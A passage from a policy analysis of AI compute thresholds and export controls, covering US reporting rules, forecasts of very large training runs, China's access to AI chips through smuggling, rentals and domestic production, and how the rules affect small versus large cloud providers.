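Under the proposed text, that programmer would probably not have had to report, because the duty fell on whoever conducted the training run, and writing code for a project is different from training its model. But it is unclear from the text who would have had to report for the project. BIS defined a company to include "any group of persons who are organized in some manner", which could describe an online community that isn't a legal entity. A run of 70 million H100-hours normally has an identifiable sponsor that pays for the chips.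 If 10,000 volunteers each lent one H100 instead, the run would take almost ten months, even if exchanging results caused no delay. BIS would then have had to decide whether each volunteer, the organisers or nobody had conducted the run.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* also argues that questions about "ownership and possession" of a model's weights do not suit projects whose many contributors work informally and across borders. The think tank feared that such questions would discourage people from contributing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can possess them, and it makes little sense to ask how the developer protects them. But the people who download the weights would not have had to report, and the developer could have answered that the weights were public. Questions about security would still have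 been relevant before publication, when a thief could take a model that its developer had not finished testing. The objection is a good reason to write separate questions for open-source developers, but a weaker reason to exempt them.

Universities could also count as companies, but few can spend $140 million on a training run or own 50,000 H100s, so the general threshold would rarely have applied to them. A research consortium might reach it with a government grant or a corporate partner, and its members would then have needed to agree on which of them conducted the run. The biology survey was a more realistic concern for most universities.

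Mozilla's strongest point was that companies had to report activities they planned within six months, but BIS did not define a plan. Suppose a start-up tells investors that it will train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in the spring if they provide $300 million. The founder could notify BIS and then have 30 days to answer detailed questions about a project that might never happen, or wait for the money and risk missing a deadline. Established developers with their own clusters rarely face this uncertainty, so the missing definition would have affected start-ups more than large companies.

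### How many models pass the thresholds

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. It put only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Seven of the twelve developers behind the 33 models were American, including Inflection AI, a comparatively small start-up. The others included the French start-up Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. So even a threshold ten times lower than BIS's would have covered only a handful of known American developers in 2025, plus any owners of large clusters. BIS's upper estimate of 15 companies looks reasonable for that period.

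Outsiders cannot count precisely how many models exceed a compute threshold. When developers reveal too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below 10^25 operations but might not have been. The problem has since got worse. Our World in Data, a research publication, reported on 2 December 2026 that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The seven largest models with estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

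Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how quickly the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will grow. Its median scenario extends past trends in spending, chip efficiency and the number of models. The other two scenarios use plausible extremes for spending and for how many developers keep up.

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
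|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These figures count models, and one company can train several, so the number of companies that have to report would be lower. But Epoch AI includes only models that meet its tests of importance, and it counts a model and its fine-tuned versions once. As the leaders move further beyond a threshold, more of the models just above it will be too ordinary to be included.

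Anthropic has since given a reason to doubt that the number above 10^26 is growing this fast. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports a 4 December statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art, which McCandlish attributed largely to better algorithms.

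According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first phase. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" still leaves open that Anthropic's largest models exceed the threshold. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover several models from a leading developer. McCandlish said that the threshold had also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

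### Will fixed thresholds reach smaller developers?

Cheaper computing will bring more developers over a fixed threshold. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year while spending on them grows about threefold. The remaining growth, about 1.5-fold a year, comes from more efficient chips and longer runs. If all of it came from cheaper computing, the cost of a run of a given size would fall by a third each year. A run of 10^26 operations that costs $140 million today would cost about $41 million in three years and $18 million in five.

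Well-funded start-ups could therefore pass the threshold of 10^26 operations within a few years, while most university groups would stay below it for much longer. By the time those start-ups pass it, the threshold would also be much less useful as a warning. GPT-6 Astra took about nine times as many operations as the threshold, and if the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will be about 900 times the threshold by late 2029.

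Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce coverage, because they let a developer build a good model without reaching the threshold. A start-up that matches Anthropic's efficiency may never need a run of 10^26 operations. This spares small developers paperwork, but it also gives governments a reason to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, though only for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Without the restriction to large developers, a 10^25 threshold would cover runs that cost about $14 million today, which many start-ups can afford.

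While writing SB 53, California legislators added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In response to opposition, they then raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later Assembly analysis. Companies below the threshold are exempt from only the heaviest duties.

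SB 53 also seems to exempt start-ups that fine-tune a very large open model with a small amount of compute. Under the legal definition published by the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that begins a run intending to pass 10^26 operations therefore qualifies, even if it runs out of money halfway.

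The laws now in force require more than answers to questions, so BIS's 333-hour figure is a poor guide to what they cost. Reliable figures for the testing and security work that the EU demands are scarce, but if it takes five full-time employees at $300,000 each, the $1.5 million a year would be about 1% of the rental cost of a 10^26 run and 11% of the rental cost of a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25. The expense would be a far greater burden for a European start-up just above that threshold than for OpenAI.

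American developers also face a growing number of state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have enacted such laws. If their definitions and deadlines differ, a small developer will pay for legal advice on each.

The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's fixed threshold could cover more developers as technology advances, which is why SB 53 requires an annual review. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only recommend changes, so a start-up that exceeds an outdated threshold will remain covered until legislators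 amend the law.

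## How have the controls changed access to computing power in China?

The controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than they want to buy, but far more than the rules were meant to allow. American companies have roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Nearly half of the compute Chinese companies use probably comes from smuggled chips or chips rented from foreign data centres. Start-ups seem to have suffered more than the largest Chinese companies, though the evidence for this is much weaker.

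### How large the gap is

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about 9 to 1, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about 7 to 1. Epoch AI's figures give a similar ratio. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. On those proportions, China had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100 equivalents, or 9%. The five largest American cloud and technology companies alone had 71%, about eight times as much.

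Chinese officials can cite a much smaller gap with the United States. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a Chinese engineer's estimate that China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States has 46%. That estimate appears to include all kinds of computing, much of which is no use for training large models.

The controls caused only part of the gap, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. But Chinese buyers would probably have more chips without the controls. According to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the major constraint on their ambitions. Epoch AI also notes that smuggled servers can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few buyers would pay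 that if they could get enough chips legally.

National totals exaggerate the gap between individual developers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips for the largest training runs, not parity. It judges that China could match the leading American runs at the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but would need millions of chips to do so by 2030.

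The largest American sites have since grown about tenfold. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Matching Colossus 2 at one site would have taken about half of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

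### Restricted chips that arrived anyway

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or gone to China in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave the median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

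The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

One disputed case, that of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also accounts for about 111,000 of the H100 equivalents in the allegations. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by almost 40%, but the median estimate falls by less because Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

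SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million H100s. The true equivalent is probably higher, because newer chips do more work per kilowatt. The estimate is still within Epoch AI's range, and SemiAnalysis published it almost a year after the period that range covers.

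The public evidence for the SemiAnalysis figure comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of the machines coming through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, that many of the servers contain AI chips.

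They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion of AI servers needs a little over 100 megawatts, so $11 billion would need around 450 megawatts. The trade figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The estimate for the rest depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

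Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot sell to China, in Chinese models. The developers could have rented the chips abroad, so the traces don't prove smuggling.

Foreign rentals may now provide more compute than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 dates from October, before BIS issued the remote access rule.

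| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | Period | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million | To the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's new chips | 880,000 | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Rentals abroad | About 1 million | 2026 | ServerNews |
| Licensed H200s | About 40,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 | Grunewald |

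Smuggled and rented chips make up about 44% of the total in this table. That agrees with Grunewald's judgement that they probably provide almost half of China's AI compute, although the table leaves out smuggling in 2026 and the output of Huawei's Chinese competitors.

The November rule puts the rented share at risk. According to Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and use foreign data centres for inference.

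### Chinese chips

Chinese manufacturers now supply more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that they had more than half of the Chinese market. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000 and had 28%.

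Huawei trails Nvidia by more in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. But Huawei's best chip has about half the speed of an H100, and Nvidia now mostly sells much faster chips. Huawei's output would therefore be 880,000 H100 equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia, or less than 4%. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026.

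Even this output depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

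The largest Chinese developers still prefer American hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman) lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The controls have probably sped up the growth of China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers, but its output is still too small to replace the chips the controls keep out.

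### What happened to the H200

The December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China came partly from concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule implementing the decision could allow sales of up to a million chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million would have increased China's AI compute by about half.

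Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, which is 4% of the possible million and equivalent to about 2% of the compute China already had. In an undated comment on the Asia Society's website, a reader says that ten approved Chinese companies had still received none because Beijing had told buyers to hold off. This is weak evidence, but it fits what happened with the H20. Epoch AI notes that China itself restricted imports of that chip after Washington lifted its restrictions.

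Beijing's likely reason was to protect demand for Chinese chips. In February 2026, Tang and Tran expected H200 sales to help Chinese companies make up for their compute shortage in the short term. With only 40,000 chips delivered, the sales can't have helped much.

Chinese start-ups need approval from both the American and Chinese governments to buy a good American chip. The Chinese government caused some of their shortage in 2026, so loosening the American controls alone would not have ended it. It is hard to say how much of the shortage it caused, because the American conditions on H200 sales also deterred buyers.

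### Large companies and start-ups

China's largest technology companies have several ways to get compute that start-ups lack. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can afford large rentals abroad. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, Alibaba also lent money to Megaspeed, a company that rented chips to it, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own AI chips. Their chip businesses, together with Huawei and Cambricon, account for 95% of Chinese shipments of AI chips that are not GPUs, according to AdValorem. A start-up that wants Chinese hardware may therefore have to buy or rent it from a competitor.

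Start-ups can still get restricted chips, but they usually pay a premium. According to Epoch AI, journalists have found Chinese sellers handling orders of dozens of chips, of 200 to 300, and in one case of 2,000. An order of 300 H100s would normally cost $7.5 million, at about $25,000 each, but $11 million to $15 million with the usual premium. A large company can spread its purchases over several legal sources, but a start-up that can't get a foreign contract has to pay the premium or use slower chips.

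Chinese chips cost less than Nvidia's, but they do less arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If a Chinese buyer pays double for a smuggled B300, that advantage falls to 1.7 times. The two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar at normal prices, so the Huawei chip is a better deal for inference than for training. Huawei's software is also less mature, and adapting code to it takes engineers that a start-up may not have.

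Little of the evidence comes directly from start-ups. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Grunewald cites reporting that Chinese financing documents list Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

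The comment on the Asia Society's site also says that DeepSeek's users regularly run into usage limits and that Zhipu, another start-up, has restricted new sign-ups to manage demand. If so, the shortage reduces start-ups' sales as well as their research, and lower sales leave them less money to spend on their next models.

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese start-ups are especially short of compute because of limited capital as well as the controls. DeepSeek is unusual because a successful hedge fund backs it. In January 2025 the Beijing start-up 01.AI said it would stop training the very largest models and leave them to big companies, mainly because of the cost.

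American start-ups, which faced no chip restrictions, made similar decisions. Inflection AI and Adept gave up competing with the leading laboratories in 2024, when Microsoft and Amazon hired away their chief executives and many of their staff. So when a Chinese start-up stops training large models, that alone does not show that the controls were the cause. The controls probably lead to such decisions sooner by raising the price of compute for companies already struggling to afford it. But Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek are still developing large models, so the controls have not driven start-ups out of the field.

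### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

DeepSeek is the main example for people who think the controls backfired. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

Several of DeepSeek's methods dealt directly with the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts, or experts, instead of using all its weights. The experts are spread over many machines, so this creates a lot of traffic. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory.

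Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that chip scarcity likely encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers now share openly. This is convincing for the methods that reduce traffic between machines, since a developer with full-speed H100s would have had less reason to invent them. It is less convincing for 8-bit arithmetic and mixture-of-experts models, which save money on any hardware.

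Developers also become more efficient without a shortage. Anthropic has far more compute than DeepSeek, yet it credits better algorithms for much of its recent progress. Scarcity did not give China an obvious lead in efficiency either. In the 2024 interview, almost two years after the controls began, Liang estimated that Chinese developers might need about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result.

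DeepSeek's chip shortage was also less severe than the story suggests. Before the controls took effect, its parent company had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, far larger than anything most start-ups had.

Some of the apparent efficiency came from distilling American models, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. This is much cheaper than reaching the same level independently. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American resources that kept Chinese companies close behind: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off all three in November 2026.

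Efficiency gains do not necessarily make up for having fewer chips. Suppose a new method lets developers get the same result with a quarter of the compute. If both sides use it, each can do four times as much, but a 9 to 1 advantage in compute is still 9 to 1. American laboratories could copy the methods DeepSeek published, but they keep many of their own secret. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that total compute matters even when the models are equally good, because it determines how widely a country can use them.

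Chinese developers have also changed what they work on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that shortages and Beijing's policies have pushed them towards other kinds of progress. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, contrasts American laboratories' spending on very compute-intensive models with China's open-model strategy. The controls probably contributed to that strategy, but the government would have encouraged industry to use cheap models anyway.

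The chip shortage seems to have pushed Chinese developers to use weak hardware unusually well, especially when connecting many chips. There is little evidence that it left them better off than they would have been with more chips, and their own executives say it left them worse off.

### How far behind the models are

RAND's commentary predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. By late 2026 they were several months behind. Wang says the American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Parekh says the lead has grown to nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under the new restrictions. These estimates compare released models. The leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap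 in research may be larger.

A lag of six to nine months is close to what the difference in compute alone would suggest. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a developer with 3.5 times less compute than its competitor is about ten months behind:

ln 3.5 / ln 4.6 ≈ 0.82 years

This comparison is rough, since laboratories don't spend a fixed share of their compute on their largest run. But it suggests that efficiency and distillation give Chinese laboratories only a small advantage, and that the controls can delay a good Chinese model by months but not prevent it. Such a delay matters more to a start-up that sells access to its model than to Tencent, which can earn money from games and advertising while it catches up.

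### Intended effects and side effects

The controls have partly achieved BIS's newer aim of holding back advanced AI in China. BIS's original aim was military, and most of the companies that lack chips are civilian, so most of the shortage is a side effect by that standard.

Chinese companies with military ties are hard to separate from those without. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying its research helped China's military modernisation, which Zhipu denied. Companies like INF Tech, which works on AI for finance and science, face the same limits as those with defence contracts, because the rules depend on where a company is headquartered. Nobody has published a count of Chinese start-ups with no military customers that lost access to chips, so their share of the total loss is unknown.

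A shortage may hurt civilian start-ups more than the armed forces. When restricted chips are scarce, they go to the buyers who can pay most or who have official support. A military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips for a priority project can probably find the money, but a start-up that needs several thousand to train a competitive model may not be able to pay twice the normal price, even though BIS's only concern about its work is that the model might be highly capable.

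## Do the rules favour large cloud companies over small ones?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have favoured the largest American cloud companies over most others that rent out AI chips abroad, but BIS never enforced it. The remote access rule of November 2026 gives American companies of any size an advantage in five countries. It also requires customer checks that probably cost small providers a larger share of their revenue than large ones. That rule was only sixteen days old on 5 December 2026, so there is little evidence of its effects.

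### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated countries and buyers

The Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, but eased this with exemptions and quotas. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes three tiers of countries. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could buy chips fairly freely for use in those countries. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and the rule in effect banned sales to all of them. Every other country was in Tier 2, including Singapore, India and Yemen.

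A company's tier depended on where its ultimate parent was based. Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

The rule tightened access for some Tier 2 countries and loosened it for others. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had been able to buy chips without a licence. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed one for any quantity, so even a limited exemption improved their access.

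| Buyer | Limit in a Tier 2 country, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Any customer using the small-order exemption | 1,699 a year, after notifying BIS |
| All ordinary buyers of larger quantities, combined | 49,901 for 2025 to 2027, or 99,802 if their government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A trusted operator approved for one country | About 320,000, phased in |
| A trusted operator approved worldwide | 7% of its own controlled computing power |

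BIS set the small-order exemption at 26.9 million TPP for each customer in a calendar year. Patel and colleagues use a TPP of 15,831 for the H100:

26,900,000 / 15,831 ≈ 1,699 H100s

On the same basis, the country quota comes to about 790 million TPP. Newer chips would have used up both limits much faster. The exemption covered fewer than 500 of Nvidia's GB300s (a version of the B300 sold with Nvidia's central processor), and the country quota covered about 13,000. One cloud company could have used up a country's quota with a single cluster costing about $1 billion.

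### Trusted operators

Companies that BIS approved as "validated end users" could bring chips into Tier 2 countries outside the quotas, without applying for a licence for each shipment. Only companies from Tier 1 countries could become "universal" validated end users, which could build in many countries. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power in Tier 1 countries, and American ones had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. "National" status was also open to companies from Tier 2 countries, but it required a separate approval for each country where a company wanted to build.

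Because the limits on universal operators were percentages, companies that already had the most chips could send the most abroad. An operator with 2 million H100 equivalents could have placed 140,000 in Malaysia, almost three times the quota shared by all ordinary buyers there. An operator with 20,000 could have placed only 1,400, fewer than any customer could buy in a year under the small-order exemption.

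Applicants also had to meet 19 requirements and get approval from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. They had to vet staff, keep detailed records, secure model weights and stop relying on Tier 3 suppliers for advanced chips and important network equipment. A company with 5,000 chips would have had to do much of the same work as one with 500,000.

The smallest providers would have lost little. The limit was 1,699 H100s, which would cost about $42 million at $25,000 each, and defenders of the rule argued that most orders were below it. The rule would have been hardest on medium-sized providers in Tier 2 countries, which wanted several thousand chips a year but would have struggled to get trusted status.

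The rule also allowed developers to train closed models (those with unpublished weights) using more than 10^26 operations only in Tier 1 countries, and they would have needed a licence to export the weights to most others. Cloud providers had to watch for customers training such a model for a Chinese company. Patel and colleagues thought this would make it effectively illegal to keep a customer's work confidential on clusters of 10,000 chips or more. That would have been a particular problem for providers that rent out bare machines without installing their own software.

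### The argument over trusting a few large companies

The terms of the rule suggest that it would have helped Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had the money to meet the security requirements and enough chips at home to satisfy the percentage limits. Patel and colleagues called the outcome "effectively regulatory capture" by the three companies. Regulatory capture usually means that companies have shaped a rule for their own benefit, and the fact that these three stood to gain doesn't prove that they shaped this one.

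The rules could constrain even large American companies. According to SemiAnalysis's data, Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have taken it up to the limit, and Oracle was far over it. Patel and colleagues expected Oracle to lose the most. They expected little effect on the largest "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which could keep expanding in Tier 1 countries and get licences for Tier 2. Local providers in Tier 2 countries and the landlords building data centres for them were likely to lose out.

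The argument for trusting only a few companies is that the government can inspect them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the controls as an attempt to steer advanced chips into "narrow, auditable corridors". BIS could audit a dozen large operators that can afford guards and careful records, but not every server room in the world.

The later dispute over whether Megaspeed smuggled some of its 136,000 chips, which the company denies, lends this argument some support. Under the Diffusion Rule's quotas, a company without trusted status could not have gathered that many H100s in any one Tier 2 country.

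However, Patel and colleagues warned that the small-order exemption would let smugglers keep buying small quantities, although they would leave more of a paper trail. Ten shell companies could have bought almost 17,000 H100s a year between them. According to CSIS, the rules were meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the leading models as well as to prevent smuggling, so part of the disadvantage for a cloud company in India or Brazil was intended.

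BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying, so the forecasts about which companies would gain or lose were never tested. What happened after that is only a partial guide to the rule's likely effects, because the largest American companies were increasing their share of the world's AI compute without it.

Malaysia was building far more data centre capacity than ordinary buyers could have filled with chips under the quota. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis was tracking about 3 gigawatts being built there over a few years. That is enough to power about 2 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, roughly 40 times the quota. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted another 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Under the Diffusion Rule, trusted operators would have had to own most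 of the chips in those data centres.

### The exclusion for American companies

The November 2026 rule replaced the tiers with a simpler test. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must report these exempt sales, and Stan says the reports are monthly.

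In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions no minimum size or special security standard for this exclusion. A small American cloud start-up therefore seems to qualify just as Amazon does, which makes the new rule easier on small American companies than trusted status would have been.

Small companies from elsewhere may be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a Malaysian provider buy up to 1,699 H100s a year after notifying BIS. The summary of the new rule mentions no exemption for small orders, so the same provider appears to need a licence for even its first server. A Japanese or European cloud company opening a site in Malaysia would also need a licence.

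The exclusion gives American companies an advantage only in serving non-Chinese customers, because they still face the limit on renting to Chinese ones. An American provider in Singapore, for example, needs a licence to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

American companies also have an advantage when buying used chips, such as those that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell. The licence requirement covers transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to buy chips from a Malaysian operator, while the exclusion can apply if an American company buys them. With fewer buyers able to act quickly, American companies may get these chips cheaply.

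Ownership of data centres in South-East Asia makes the effect on small companies harder to judge. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 16% of the region's data centres are built by their users, compared with 48% of live capacity in the United States. The other 84% are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling for other companies' computers. The landlords include American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies with Chinese links.

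The Chinese-linked operators are the most exposed, because they don't qualify for the exclusion and their main tenants now need licences as well. The two biggest, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators, so some of the most exposed companies are very large by local standards.

American private equity firms own four of those ten operators and are considering selling them. If a buyer from another country took over, the operator would lose its American parent and so the exclusion for any chips it buys itself. Garcia Herrero leaves open whether the big American cloud companies will take over space that Chinese tenants leave. If they do, the rule will have shifted business from local landlords' Chinese customers to the largest American companies, though the landlords could still collect rent.

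### Delayed deals and cautious lenders

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled after the November rule. AIAIAI.FYI does not list the contracts, separate delays from cancellations, or specify whether a five-year contract counts at its full value or only for one year. The figure is therefore a useful sign of how much business the rule disrupted, but not an estimate of lost revenue. It is also separate from the $11 billion of suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues found in public statistics.

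Reports on lending give a smaller figure. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarises a Bloomberg report on four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. A project could appear in both totals, once for its loan and once for its cloud contract, so adding them could count it twice. The loans were for operators serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so they provide little evidence about small providers. If a small provider lost a $5 million contract, either total would barely change.

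Lenders' reaction may still hurt small companies more than the rule itself. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want proof of a US export licence before borrowers can draw money to buy advanced chips. American cloud giants can fund much of their construction with their own cash or bonds, but data centres in South-East Asia depend mainly on bank loans. Since 2023, operators there have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks share.

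Suppose a local provider has borrowed $100 million at 8% interest for a building and its power supply. If it waits six months for a licence to buy chips, it pays $4 million in interest while the site earns nothing. An American competitor that qualifies for the exclusion avoids that wait.

Suppliers have become cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean news outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, two server makers, have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. The rule's grace period does little to help those customers, because it covers only shipments already on their way on 19 November that arrive by 21 December.

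Some providers were financially fragile for other reasons. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors worry young AI cloud companies are taking on too much debt. If one of them fails in the coming months, the November rule may have contributed without being the main cause.

### Why customer checks cost small providers more

Much of the cost of checking customers and their owners under the remote access rule does not depend on how many customers a provider has. A provider needs a written procedure, trained staff, software that compares customers with lists of restricted companies, and legal advice on difficult cases, such as customers with Chinese minority investors. A large provider can apply the same advice to hundreds of similar customers.

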